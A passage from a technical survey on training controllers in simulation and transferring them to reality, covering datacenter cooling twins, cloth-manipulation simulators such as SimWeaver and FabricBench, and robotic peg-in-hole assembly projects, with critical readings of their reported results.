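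To train the policy, Meta started the simulator from real past situations, tried different airflows in each, and trained a neural network on the choices that earned the most reward. The policy controls one number, the setpoint for the total airflow into the hall. Too little air lets the cold aisle warm up or hot air flow back into it, and too much wastes fan power and water. The old controller computed the airflow from a few readings using a simple formula.

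In 2021, Meta let the policy control the airflow directly in a pilot at one of its datacenter regions. Over about two years, the policy reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta reports that temperatures never left their permitted range. By August 2026, Meta had extended the method to its air-cooled datacenters, although most of its newest AI datacenters use liquid cooling.

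So at least one real cooling system has had a usable simulator. The saving covers only the supply fans, and Meta doesn't describe a controlled trial like the one Luo and colleagues ran on alternating days, though it does compare the policy's airflow with the old controller's setpoint. Because fan power rises with roughly the cube of airflow, cutting airflow by a little over 7% is enough to cut fan power by 20%. The average change may therefore have been small, and if so, the simulator only had to be accurate fairly close to normal operating conditions.

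### The Frontier supercomputer

Liquid cooling avoids the hardest part to simulate, the movement of air around the racks. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, pumps coolant directly through its cabinets. The coolant passes its heat to a water loop with three active branches, which carries the heat to cooling towers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) describes a digital twin of this system and compares it with 47,186 records from 2023, taken every ten minutes. The twin's predictions of the returning water's temperature were typically off by 2.0 to 2.7%.

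They then used the twin to choose, at each step, the water flow and supply temperature that would use the least energy while keeping the returning water at or below 42°C, three degrees under the equipment's limit. When they also restricted how fast these settings could change, the calculated saving in pump and tower-fan energy was 27.8% over the year. Nobody has measured this saving, and a pilot on part of the system is still future work.

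The twin's close match with the records is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it looks. The twin predicts the temperature of the returning water by dividing the recorded heat by the flow and the coolant's heat capacity, then adding the result to the measured supply temperature. But Jadhav and Liu found that the monitoring system had calculated the recorded heat from the same flow and the measured supply and return temperatures, using a heat capacity of 3,709. If they had used that value in the twin too, its predictions would have exactly matched the recorded temperatures.

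Jadhav and Liu used 3,500, a standard value for the coolant, instead of 3,709. Nearly all of the bias they report comes from this choice, so we learn very little from the comparison about how the real plant behaves, though they regard the difference as a genuine test. Dividing by 3,500 makes every predicted temperature rise 6% too large. In the hottest branch the average rise is 13.8°C, so the prediction should be about 0.82°C too high, or 2.4% of the average return temperature of about 34°C. They report a bias of 2.43% for this branch. For the other two branches the same calculation gives 1.7%, and they report 1.69% and 1.72%.

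The comparison also left out the pumps and towers, although the whole saving comes from them. The tower fans account for 73% of the energy in the calculation, and Jadhav and Liu say that their simplified fan formula gives the direction of the saving rather than its exact size. If the pump formula uses the square of the flow instead of the cube, the saving falls from 27.8% to 21.3%.

The proposed settings also take the plant partly outside the recorded conditions, although the average flow and supply temperature are individually well within their recorded ranges.

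| | In the 2023 records | Proposed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Average water flow | 257 kg/s | 189 kg/s |
| Average supply temperature | 20.1°C | 22.6°C |
| Supply temperature in a sample July week | 24–28°C | 28–32°C |
| Return temperature in that week | Well below 42°C | Near 42°C throughout |

However, the proposed combination of lower flow and warmer supply water is new. In summer, the real pumps ran at 350 to 400 kg/s. The energy balance should still hold at 42°C, but the twin's assumption that the heat exchangers transfer a fixed fraction of the available heat is less certain, as is the accuracy of the tower formula. The change is probably in the right direction, since the real pumps typically moved about one and a half times as much water as the temperature limit required, but the records aren't enough to confirm the size of the saving.

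Oak Ridge and the computer maker HPE developed another twin of Frontier's cooling system, which *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen-Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents and uses to train RL policies. The policies control the cooling towers and the valves for individual groups of servers. The best one used 13% less tower energy than standard rules, again in simulation. The developers next plan to run policies in *shadow mode*, where a policy receives live data and its recommendations are logged, but the plant doesn't act on them.

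### Does the number of settings explain the disagreement?

These results are hard to compare because they cover different equipment. Meta's 20% is for supply fans, Jadhav and Liu's 27.8% is for pumps and tower fans, and Zhang and colleagues' 4.09% is for a whole cooling system, including chillers. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve. Live results are also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of datacenter control from their abstracts. Of these, 18 had tested their method only in simulation, and five had reached physical hardware or a working facility.

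Researchers who have worked with live datacenters disagree about simulators. Meta relies on one, but Zhan and colleagues, who trained their controller on a working datacenter's logs, consider policies trained in simulation "hardly deployable" there. The number of settings may explain the disagreement. Meta's policy chooses a single airflow, while Luo and colleagues' program had to choose twelve values at once. If each setting has ten possible levels, one setting gives ten options and twelve give a trillion. Having so many more options makes training far more likely to exploit an error in the simulator. With a single setting, engineers can also inspect the simulator's response over the whole range and compare it with past operation.

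This explanation is plausible, but the two projects differ in other ways. Meta's outside-air system has no chillers to coordinate, and Luo and colleagues decided against a simulator because of its cost, not its accuracy.

Evidence from other buildings also shows that a simulator can work for controlling several settings at once. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a policy trained only in an EnergyPlus twin of a house ran the real heating with no further training. It set the heating water temperature and the zone valves, and kept the rooms comfortable with few exceptions. However, the twin didn't reproduce how much the sun warmed the house.

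Such faults do less harm when the task is to hold a temperature, since the policy can use sensor readings to correct itself. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, found that controllers still controlled temperature well after being trained on building models with deliberately wrong thermal properties. Saving energy is harder, because the plant's thermometers show whether a room is too warm but not whether a different combination of chillers and pumps would have used less power. The policy has to rely on what it learned in the simulator to choose between those combinations.

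A hotel provides the opposite case, a simulator that fails for a single setting. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sets how far to open the chilled-water valve of each cooling unit every five minutes. The researchers had no physics simulator, so they built a simulator from the hotel's logs. It found the seven most similar past moments and predicted that the temperature would change as it had then.

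The old controller had opened the valves because rooms were hot, so open valves and hot rooms occurred together in the logs. For some units, the simulator copied this correlation instead of the valve's effect. For most of the units that cool individual rooms, moving the simulated valve had no effect. Ali and colleagues added physical corrections for each unit, but the simulator remained fragile. Policies trained in it from scratch also drifted into situations that the logs didn't cover, and every remedy that worked brought them back towards the recorded data. Ali and colleagues eventually dropped the simulator and now train the policy every night directly on the recorded actions and their results.

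Cooling plants are hard to simulate partly because they have many settings, but also because a simulator has to predict what each setting causes over the range the policy will try. Meta's equations already include the effect of airflow on temperature, whereas a model built from logs can learn a valve's effect only if the old controller sometimes set that valve differently in similar conditions.

The hotel project comes closest to comparing simulator-trained and data-trained control on the same equipment, but both versions have run only in shadow mode, without controlling the equipment. The newer, data-trained version has run this way on 104 units. Ali and colleagues say that only a trial with real control can show whether either version beats the existing system. Even if the data-trained version did better than the older one, that would not be evidence against physics-based simulators like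 Meta's, because the older version learned in a simulator made from logs.

These projects also differ in cost. Meta runs many datacenters with a similar design, so it can reuse much of the work on one simulator, while the owner of a single hotel would have to pay for all of it. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a live trial in a house that compared RL with model predictive control, which uses a model of the building to plan ahead at each step. The two needed similar amounts of data, but Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up RL in another house would take about a third less engineering work than model predictive control.

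*Building2Building* (2026) proposes avoiding separate models by training policies on a large collection of different simulated buildings, chosen so that the real one should fall within their range. This is domain randomisation applied to whole buildings. To do the same, a datacenter operator would need a collection that varied the things nobody has measured, such as the airflow through each server.

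## Why cloth, bags and other deformable objects are hard to simulate

Besides datacenter cooling, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues named tasks with deformable objects as too complex to model. These objects, such as cloth, bags, foam and food, change shape when a robot handles them. Simulators model rigid objects much better. *SoftMimicGen* (2026), which presents a system for generating simulated training data with soft objects, says that generating data this way had previously worked only for rigid objects, "which are easy to simulate". In 2026, however, two research groups reported policies that learned from simulated data and folded real T-shirts in about nine of ten attempts.

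### What a simulator has to track

Six numbers describe where a rigid block is, three for its position and three for its orientation. Cloth can bend anywhere, so a simulator divides it into small triangles and tracks every corner point. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated fabric-handling tests, uses a T-shirt with 9,371 such points, so its shape at a single moment takes 28,113 numbers. A robot with two grippers directly moves only the few points it holds, and gravity, friction and the fabric's stiffness determine where the rest go.

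A crumpled shirt also hides most of its surface from a camera. That makes the policy's task harder, and it makes the simulator harder to check because nobody can measure the shirt's exact folds at the start of a real trial.

Contact is also hard to simulate, because any part of a shirt can touch any other part, while a block on a table touches it in a few places. The layers of a shirt are only about a millimetre thick, so one can pass through another in a single time step, which leaves the simulated shirt in a tangle that no real shirt could form.

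The way cloth moves depends on properties that robot builders rarely know. Woven cloth strongly resists stretching along its threads, stretches more easily on the diagonal, and hardly resists bending. Its weight, friction and air drag also matter. Textile laboratories have instruments that measure how fabric stretches and bends, and *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used them to measure the fabrics for a new cloth simulator. But a household robot can't run such tests on every garment it picks up.

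### Springs, rules and elastic triangles

The simplest cloth model is a *mass-spring* system, a net of small weights joined by springs. A program can compute the forces from the current positions, move every weight a little, and repeat. This method, called explicit integration, works only with very short time steps. A single weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k stays stable only if the step is shorter than 2√(m/k). With a longer step, the weight overshoots further each time until the simulation "explodes".

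If a simulated T-shirt weighs 150 grams and has 9,371 points, each point weighs about 16 milligrams. With springs of 1,000 newtons per metre, the longest usable time step is about a quarter of a millisecond, so each second of motion takes about 4,000 steps. A finer mesh makes each point lighter, which requires even shorter steps.

Implicit integration avoids this limit by looking for positions that balance the forces at the end of the step. For a step of length h, it finds the positions x that minimise

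(1/2h²) Σ m |x − x̂|² + E(x),

where x̂ is where each point would have coasted to with no forces from the fabric, and E is the energy stored in stretched and bent cloth. The first term keeps the points close to their coasting path, and the second keeps the fabric close to its natural shape. Implicit integration remains stable with much longer steps, but each one requires solving a large system of equations, with 28,113 unknowns for this T-shirt.

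*Position-based dynamics* (PBD) skips most of the force calculation. The program lets all the points keep moving at their current velocity, then works through a list of rules such as "these two neighbours are 5 millimetres apart". If they are 6 millimetres apart, it moves each one half a millimetre towards the other. Correcting one pair disturbs the next, so the program goes through the list several times and then stops. PBD is simple and rarely becomes unstable, which made it popular for robot simulators. However, the cloth becomes stretchier when the program makes fewer passes, so its stiffness depends on the software settings as well as the fabric. FabricBench lists overstretching and layers that pass through each other as typical faults.

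The *finite element method* (FEM) treats each triangle as a small piece of elastic material. The energy E depends on how far the triangle has stretched along each thread direction, how far it has sheared, and how sharply it bends against its neighbours. The settings for stretching, shearing and bending correspond to quantities that a textile laboratory can measure. FEM is slow, especially when the solver also guarantees that no surfaces cross. FabricBench reports that one such solver, in the simulator Genesis, took 35.9 milliseconds per step in a test, while its own solver took 4.8.

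### Four simulators and three real cloths

Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation*, compared simulated cloth with real cloth in motion. They used a towel, a linen cloth and a chequered cloth, each 50 by 70 centimetres. Two robot arms held each cloth by two corners. In one test the arms flung it forward through the air, and in the other they slowly lowered it onto a table and dragged it. A depth camera recorded the cloth's surface as a cloud of points 30 times a second.

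The researchers then reproduced the motions in four engines. MuJoCo models cloth with springs, Flex uses position-based dynamics, and Bullet and SOFA use finite elements. The researchers tuned each engine separately for every cloth and motion, with up to 500 runs of each of two search methods, and kept the best settings.

Their main error measure is a one-way Chamfer distance. For each point v of the simulated mesh V, it takes the nearest point p in the real cloud P and averages the distances:

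CD(V, P) = (1/|V|) Σ min |v − p|,

where |v − p| adds up the differences in the three coordinates. The results appear to be in metres.

| Cloth and motion | MuJoCo | Bullet | Flex | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel, fling | 0.079 | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.078 |
| Chequered, fling | 0.067 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 0.068 |
| Linen, fling | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.160 | 0.061 |
| Towel, drag | 0.079 | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
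| Chequered, drag | 0.076 | 0.094 | 0.072 | 0.102 |
| Linen, drag | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.073 |

For comparison, the researchers applied the same measure to pairs of real cloths. During the fling, the chequered and linen cloths differed by 0.036 or 0.054, depending on which cloth they measured from. Even the best simulated fling, at 0.061, was further from the real cloth than these two cloths were from each other.

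These figures probably understate the errors because, as in the Kalibre tests, the researchers measured them on the same data they had used for tuning. A new motion would be harder to simulate. The one-way distance can also miss a serious mistake. If the simulated cloth is folded in half on top of a flat real cloth, every simulated point has a real point nearby, so the error is close to zero. RGBench therefore also measures from the real points to the simulated mesh, which would reveal the uncovered half.

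Averaged over all engines and cloths, the error was 0.109 in the fling and 0.083 in the slower drag. In a slow motion, the cloth's shape depends largely on its weight, the grippers and the table. In a fling, its momentum and the air also matter, and errors accumulate. But the drag's lower average came almost entirely from Bullet and Flex, which had done badly in the fling, while MuJoCo and SOFA were no more accurate in the drag than in the fling. The real cloths also behaved more alike in the drag. The chequered and linen cloths differed by only about 0.02, so the simulation errors were still large compared with that difference.

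SOFA and Bullet both use finite elements but got very different results in the fling, so the choice of method didn't determine the ranking. Blanco-Mulero and colleagues found Bullet hard to tune because the same settings also affected how it held the cloth. They recommended MuJoCo, partly because SOFA had no robot models. Citing a 2018 paper on training with RL in simulation, they also noted that the gap matters less in tasks without fast movements, such as folding a cloth diagonally. Some cloth tasks therefore already had a simulator worth trying when Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote.

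### Measured fabrics help more with slow motions

RGBench's simulator combines finite elements with implicit integration and runs on a graphics processor. In its developers' tests on the chequered cloth from the same benchmark, the error in the drag fell from 0.072, the best earlier result, to 0.039, but the error in the fling fell only from 0.067 to 0.062. Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement in the fling partly to noise in the recorded gripper positions, but their own recordings of real garments show the same pattern. For a T-shirt, the error, measured from the real points to the mesh, was 0.013 when folding and 0.042 when flinging.

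Stretching, bending, thickness and weight could be measured directly, but friction and damping were fitted to the motion of one garment and reused for all the others. A fling depends heavily on damping, so reusing one garment's values may be part of the reason it improved so little.

In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three other simulators, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, using measured material properties and otherwise default settings. They filmed 20 real trials of each task with motion-capture cameras, then divided each simulator's error by the typical difference between one real trial and the average of all 20. A score of 1 means the simulator was about as far from that average as a typical real trial.

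For satin, the simulators' error was 0.7 to 1.5 times the ordinary variation between real trials when the cloth was slowly stretched, 8 to 20 times when it sagged under its own weight, and 8.5 to 128 times when it was flung. The stretching result is weaker than it looks, because the real trials varied so much that a less accurate simulator could still score well. Foam blocks were difficult in every test, and even the best simulator for each movement had an error 10 to 15 times the ordinary variation. These ratios are high partly because the real trials varied so little, so we can't tell from them whether a robot would fail.

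GAUGE also explains why measuring a fabric may not be enough to simulate it. Isaac Sim and Newton treat cloth as if it responds equally in every direction, although woven cloth doesn't, and Genesis has no separate setting for shear. When the measurements implied a combination that a simulator couldn't represent, GAUGE had to use a fixed value instead.

### SimWeaver

In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RGBench's simulator to train policies for two robot arms, then ran them on real arms with no further training. They started with π0.5, a pretrained robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. For each task, they fine-tuned a copy on 200 simulated demonstrations and tested it in 23 consecutive real trials.

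| Task | Successes out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Put a snack in a plastic bag and lift it | 20 |
| Fold a T-shirt | 21 |
| Flatten a wrinkled T-shirt | 19 |
| Flatten a silk cloth | 22 |
| Grasp a silk cloth with both arms | 23 |

The total is 105 out of 115, or 91%, with a 95% confidence interval from 85% to 95%. The uncertainty for a single task is much larger. For example, the result for flattening a T-shirt is compatible with a true rate from 63% to 93%.

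A program produced the demonstrations without a human operator. Because it ran inside the simulator, it could read the position of every point on the cloth, including hidden ones. It chose two suitable places to grasp, such as neighbouring corners, checked whether the grasp had worked and retried if it hadn't. The policy then learned to imitate the movements from camera images alone.

SimWeaver uses imitation, which requires less of the simulator than RL does. The physics has to be right only for competent movements, and the policy has no reward to raise by exploiting the simulator's errors. SimWeaver is therefore good evidence that simulation can replace real demonstrations of handling cloth, but much weaker evidence that a robot could learn to handle it by trial and error in the same simulator.

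The grippers can't detect touch, so they close with nearly full force to prevent slipping, which leaves almost no room between the jaws for several layers of cloth. If a simulator pushes the layers apart while the jaws push them together, the cloth can shake or shoot away. To avoid this, SimWeaver switches off contact between layers of cloth in a small region around each jaw. In an active region just outside it, the simulator must separate any layers that have crossed before they move further from the jaw. The active region shrinks as the gripper closes and grows as it opens.

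The physics between the jaws is therefore deliberately wrong to keep the grasp stable, but the error stays there and hardly affects the rest of the cloth. When the developers replayed one successful folding sequence 100 times from a fresh start, it worked every time.

SimWeaver's developers also compared simulators by having two arms grasp and lift the same garment. In Isaac Sim, using PBD cloth, the arms never grasped it. In Newton, using a solver called vertex block descent (VBD), they always did, but 77.5% of trials ended with the gripper passing through the cloth and the other 22.5% ended with the simulation exploding. Neither problem occurred in SimWeaver. The developers chose the test and ran their competitors' software themselves, though with the officially recommended settings.

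Their later work on FabricBench repeated the comparison with a recorded movement that had also worked on a real robot. In Isaac Sim, the simulated robot grasped the shirt in 3 of 45 trials and failed to hold it in any. With Newton's VBD solver, it held the shirt in 39 trials but never released it, because the fingers stayed stuck in the fabric. With the new FabricBench solver, it grasped, held and released the shirt in all 45.

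Many simulators have no true static friction, which makes it hard for a simulated gripper to both hold cloth and let it go. A loaded contact creeps at a speed of ε(1 − √(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the load as a fraction of the friction limit and ε is a small speed chosen for numerical convenience. At half the limit, the cloth creeps at 0.29ε and gradually slides out of the gripper. Developers can prevent this by setting the friction coefficient μ too high, but then the cloth won't come off the finger. When cloth wraps around a finger through an angle θ, friction can multiply the resistance to a pull by e^(μθ). For half a turn, that is a factor of 2.6 with μ = 0.3 and 23 with μ = 1.

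FabricBench records where each piece of cloth first touched the finger and holds it there until the force exceeds the friction limit. It also checks each whole triangle in the cloth mesh for contact, because a narrow finger can pass between the corners. The T-shirt came off the fingers in all 20 trials with this check, and in 7 of 20 when the developers checked only the corners.

Older simulators often avoid the problem by attaching the cloth to the gripper whenever the jaws close near it. In FabricBench, this shortcut reduced one policy's successes at lifting silk from 19 to 9 out of 50, because small fluctuations in the gripper command kept detaching the cloth.

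SimWeaver takes its fabric properties from RGBench's library of real fabrics, whose stretching, bending, thickness and weight were measured with laboratory instruments. Users assign each simulated object to a class of fabric and get that class's values, so they don't need to measure the particular item they are simulating.

The library may contribute less to SimWeaver's success than the contact handling. In FabricBench, the developers varied stretching stiffness, bending stiffness and weight between half and double their normal values, which hardly changed the outcomes of folding or of picking up and placing cloth. Flinging was sensitive mainly to air damping. Rough fabric values are probably good enough for these tasks, which would help in simulating fabrics that nobody has measured.

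The difficulty came from the cameras as well as the cloth physics. Without random changes to the colours and brightness of the training images, success on the real robot fell to zero in all five tasks. Three cameras of the same model, with identical settings, produced visibly different colours. Another policy, which used shape data from depth cameras instead of colour images, failed at every task because the cameras captured too few points on the silk and the black grippers. Earlier projects had used depth data to transfer policies from simulation to real robots, but mostly for ordinary fabrics that depth cameras capture well.

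SimWeaver compared simulated with real training data only for grasping silk. On a table with an unfamiliar texture, a policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in 13% of trials, while one trained on 200 simulated demonstrations succeeded in all of them. The simulated set was larger and included thousands of other textures, so the comparison tests varied data more than accurate physics. But variety is also the main thing that simulation makes cheap. SimWeaver estimates that a usable simulated demonstration costs $0.03, compared with $2.71 for a real one.

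### The same group's harder test

FabricBench also ran policies on a real robot, again using π0.5 and 200 simulated demonstrations per task. Success rates were much lower than in simulation. The table gives the rates from 50 simulated and 20 real trials of each task.

| Task | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pack a snack in a bag | 92% | 85% |
| Lift silk | 98% | 70% |
| Flatten silk | 86% | 65% |
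| Flatten a T-shirt | 82% | 55% |
| Carry a bag | 66% | 50% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 36% | 35% |

FabricBench reports an average real-world success rate of 60%, compared with 91% for SimWeaver. The largest drop was in folding, but the policy did just as badly in simulation, so a mismatch between the simulator and reality doesn't explain it. FabricBench's results may be lower possibly because it trained with batches of 8 examples instead of 32 for the same number of steps, so the policy processed a quarter as much data. The tasks and the definitions of success may also differ. In lifting silk, however, the 28-point difference between simulation and reality suggests a remaining gap in the physics or the images.

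The benchmark also varied how crumpled the cloth was at the start. All six policies tested had trained on lightly folded T-shirts, which they flattened in 70 to 92% of simulated trials. They succeeded in only 6 to 14% of trials that began with the most deformed shapes. Changing the shirt's colour and pattern usually reduced success much less. Accurate physics alone won't solve this problem, because the demonstrations have to cover enough of the shapes cloth can take. A simulator can generate those shapes easily, but somebody still has to decide which ones to include.

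### SIM1

Two months before SimWeaver, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory published similar results for folding T-shirts in *SIM1 Physics-Aligned Simulator as Zero-Shot Data Scaler in Deformable Worlds*. They scanned real garments with a laser, then ran identical movements on the real and simulated robots, adjusting the simulated fabric's settings until the two looked the same. SIM1 uses a VBD solver, which ordinarily passes a pull through the mesh so slowly that distant parts of the cloth lag behind the gripper. To correct this, SIM1 activates extra springs wherever an edge has stretched too far, which spreads the pull across the cloth within one step.

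Human operators recorded 200 demonstrations by controlling the simulated robot. SIM1 keeps the grasps and releases from these recordings unchanged, uses a generative model to generate new movements between them, and removes implausible results with a learned filter. This expanded the 200 demonstrations to more than 10,000.

Fine-tuning π0.5 on real data still gave the best results in familiar conditions. It succeeded in 97% of attempts after training on 200 real demonstrations and 87% after training on 200 simulated ones. As the amount of data grew, it took about 15 simulated demonstrations to match one real one, or about five when the textures were unfamiliar. Policies trained in simulation did better than those trained on real data when lighting, textures or positions changed. The project's main reported result is 90% success on real robots without any real training data.

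The closest thing to an independent replication of SIM1 comes from a competitor. SimWeaver's developers ran SIM1's released code on SIM1's own T-shirt task, and only 24% of the generated demonstrations succeeded. When they replayed one successful sequence 100 times with identical commands, it worked only 13 times. A simulated grasp on cloth either holds or fails completely, and tiny numerical differences can decide which.

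This result casts doubt on SIM1's contact physics but doesn't refute its success on real robots. As long as the filter removes the failures, a low yield mainly means that more simulation is needed to produce the same amount of usable data. SimWeaver also didn't repeat the real-robot trials. FabricBench isn't an independent replication of SimWeaver, because many of the same people worked on both.

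### How much of the 2019 premise remains

Thin, dry fabrics are no longer too complex to model when they are handled fairly slowly. Fast motion is less clear. Simulators still predict flings poorly, yet SimWeaver's demonstrations for flattening cloth include a fling, and the policies usually worked. This is probably because the cloth only has to end up flat, and the policy can correct it based on how it landed. A robot that had to throw a cloth onto an exact spot would depend much more on accurate prediction.

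Thick garments remain difficult to simulate even when the robot moves slowly. FabricBench's solver had the lowest error in 13 of 14 comparisons with real garments, and the exception was folding a hoodie. A real gripper's jaws stop when they meet a thick bunch of fabric, but the simulated hoodie was a single thin layer. RGBench leaves wet cloth for future work, so its tests don't cover a robot unloading a washing machine.

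FabricBench also leaves out rope, soft solids (including many foods and most living tissue), and materials such as dough that keep a new shape after being pressed. The large errors for foam in GAUGE suggest that soft solids will be harder to simulate than cloth, and foam is a simple case. A foam block is uniform, and the researchers could cut samples from the same material and test them in a machine, which a surgical robot can't do with the tissue it is operating on.

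## Why assembling many different parts is hard to simulate

Most manufactured parts are rigid, which makes them easier to simulate than cloth. A few dimensions describe a steel peg and its hole, and engineers can model the peg's insertion well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that assembly is hard to simulate because the objects vary. Each new object that a robot arm has to assemble has its own shape, clearance (the gap between mating parts), friction, fixture and ways of failing.

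A factory that makes one product for years can spread the cost of special fixtures and hand-tuned motions over many copies. *Factory* (Narang, Storey et al., 2022) points out that such fixtures and tuning are too expensive for plants that make many products in small numbers. Building a separate simulator for every part would be too expensive for the same reason. Since 2022, however, researchers have trained robots in simulation on up to a hundred different assemblies, and some of the resulting policies can insert parts they weren't trained on.

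### How a peg enters a hole

Suppose a robot has to put a peg 4 mm across into a hole 10 mm deep. Under the usual industrial standard, the hole is only about 0.1 mm wider than the peg.

1. The robot searches for the hole. Its estimate of the hole's position may be wrong by a millimetre or more, so the peg lands on the surface beside the hole and the robot slides it around.
2. One edge of the peg drops over the rim. The robot can locate the hole from this first contact, but the contact also pushes the peg sideways and may twist it in the gripper.
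3. The robot straightens the peg. At depth L, a peg with clearance c can tilt by only about c/L radians, which is 1.2° at 5 mm and 0.6° at 10 mm.
4. If the peg tilts too far, it touches the hole at two points, the rim on one side and its own tip on the other. Friction at both points can then jam it. The robot can often free a jammed peg by pushing in a different direction. In the worst case, called wedging, the two contact forces press directly against each other, and the peg stays stuck however hard the robot pushes. For a peg of diameter d and a friction coefficient μ, wedging is possible only while the depth is less than about μd.
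5. The peg slides to the bottom, where it is seated.

Small errors in a simulator can change what happens at nearly every step. A simulated hole that is 0.1 mm too narrow leaves no clearance, while one that is 0.1 mm too wide lets the peg tilt twice as far as a real one, so a policy can learn to insert the peg at an angle that would jam on the real robot. If the real friction coefficient is 0.4 but the simulator uses 0.2, the real peg can wedge at depths of up to 1.6 mm, but the simulated peg can wedge only up to 0.8 mm.

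*Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park et al., 2026) tested how errors of shape affect a simulation. MuJoCo computes collisions using each shape's convex hull, the form it would have if tightly wrapped, which fills in any hole. Programmers therefore have to build a hole from several convex pieces, and the programs that do this automatically tend to leave bits of wall inside the opening. The researchers placed a simulated 16 mm peg upright and exactly centred above a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, then let it drop. The peg stopped on the rim or jammed when the pieces came from three standard methods at their default settings, but it fell straight in when they were computed exactly from the hole's outline.

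### From one nut to a hundred assemblies

Speed was an early obstacle. A detailed model of a nut on a bolt produces about 16,000 contacts, and before 2022 the best general-purpose simulator ran a single pair at a twentieth of real speed. Narang and colleagues at NVIDIA stored each part as a three-dimensional grid of distances to the part's surface, so the program could quickly look up where two parts touched. They also merged contacts that pushed in similar directions, leaving about 300. One graphics card could then simulate more than 1,000 nuts and bolts in real time.

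Faster physics simulation didn't remove the work of modelling each part. The team built 60 models for a standard assembly test board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Computer-aided design (CAD) files for the board were public, but in those files the pegs, nuts and gears had the wrong clearances, the two halves of a network connector overlapped, and the USB socket lacked the features that fit the plug.

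NVIDIA and its university partners later worked with more parts and with real robots. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained policies for pegs and gears in simulation and ran them on a real arm. *AutoMate* (Tang, Akinola and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 100 two-part assemblies. *SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) added a short period of training on the real robot, and *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (Hansen, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on 90 of the 100 assemblies.

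| Project | Parts | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot | What a new part required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Nut and bolt | 74% | Not tested | Accurate CAD model, training |
| IndustReal | 6 pegs, 3 gears, 2 connectors | 89% for pegs, 82% for gears | 83% | CAD model, training for each family of parts |
| AutoMate, separate policies | 100 (20 on the real robot) | 81.5% | 86.5% | Repaired CAD model, its own training |
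| AutoMate, one shared policy | 20 | 80% | 84.5% | Repaired CAD model, a separate policy to copy |
| SPARR | 10 | Above 99% | 95–100% | The same as a separate AutoMate policy, plus half an hour of real training |
| Hansen and colleagues | 90, plus 10 unseen | 55%, and 56% on unseen parts | Not tested | Approximate position of the socket |

The rates measure slightly different tasks. The 74% in the first row covers picking up, placing and tightening the nut, while most of the others cover only the insertion.

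Solid parts can overlap in simulation, and a policy can learn to exploit this, for example by forcing a peg through the wall of a hole. In IndustReal, Tang and colleagues discouraged this by discarding every training attempt with an overlap of more than 1 mm and giving the remaining attempts less weight the more the parts overlapped. Success in simulation rose from below 40% to about 85%. On the real robot, nearly all the failures happened because the part slipped in the gripper or the peg wedged.

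The same training method had an average success rate of only 38% on AutoMate's 100 assemblies. Tang and colleagues improved it by exploiting the fact that two parts are easier to take apart than to put together. For each assembly, the simulated robot recorded 100 successful ways of pulling the parts apart, and the policy earned extra reward for following one of those paths in reverse. This raised the average to 81.5%, and 55 of the assemblies reached at least 90%. Thin plugs and sockets with step-like interiors were among the hardest. On the real robot, the separate policies and the shared one each had 200 trials, and both came within about four percentage points of their success rates in simulation.

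These results are good evidence against the claim that modelling many parts is impractical, but the parts were easier than typical industrial ones. Most of the original CAD models overlapped when assembled, so the researchers moved the surfaces apart to leave a total clearance of 1 mm and 3D-printed the altered parts. The real parts were therefore copies of the simulated ones, whereas in a factory the model has to match a part that already exists. The wide clearance also makes insertion easier. At a depth of 10 mm, it lets the peg tilt by about 6°, ten times as far as the 4 mm peg's 0.1 mm clearance allows.

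All 100 assemblies also had just two parts, which went together roughly from above. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) went further, training policies in simulation with randomised physics and a limit on the force the robot could use. On a real robot, these policies pushed snap-fit connectors together and assembled a set of planetary gears, which took separate skills for inserting parts, meshing gears and threading nuts.

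Guo and colleagues later found a larger gap between simulation and reality. They chose ten AutoMate assemblies on which policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation. On the real robot, the policies succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts on the four assemblies for which the paper gives exact figures, and the average for all ten was probably around 70%. That is lower than AutoMate's 86.5%, even though Guo and colleagues added errors only half as large to the socket's position. The two studies used different sets of parts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but near-perfect success in simulation didn't guarantee a reliable policy on the real robot.

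To close the gap, they kept the policy trained in simulation and trained a second one on the real robot to make small corrections to the first policy's movements. The second policy used two cameras on the robot's wrist, so it could respond to details missing from the CAD model, such as manufacturing defects or which way round a USB plug fits. Half an hour of practice per part, with no human help, raised the success rate to 95–100%.

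Guo and colleagues say that industry typically requires a success rate of at least 95%. With 20 test attempts per part, a method that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate of about 83%, so the combined results for the ten parts are more convincing than the result for any single part.

### When modelling pays for itself

Whether modelling is practical also depends on what it would replace. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to model an assembly task, a robot can learn the same task in 2 hours of real practice, and an hour of either costs the same. Modelling the task would then cost 20 times as much as having the robot practise it.

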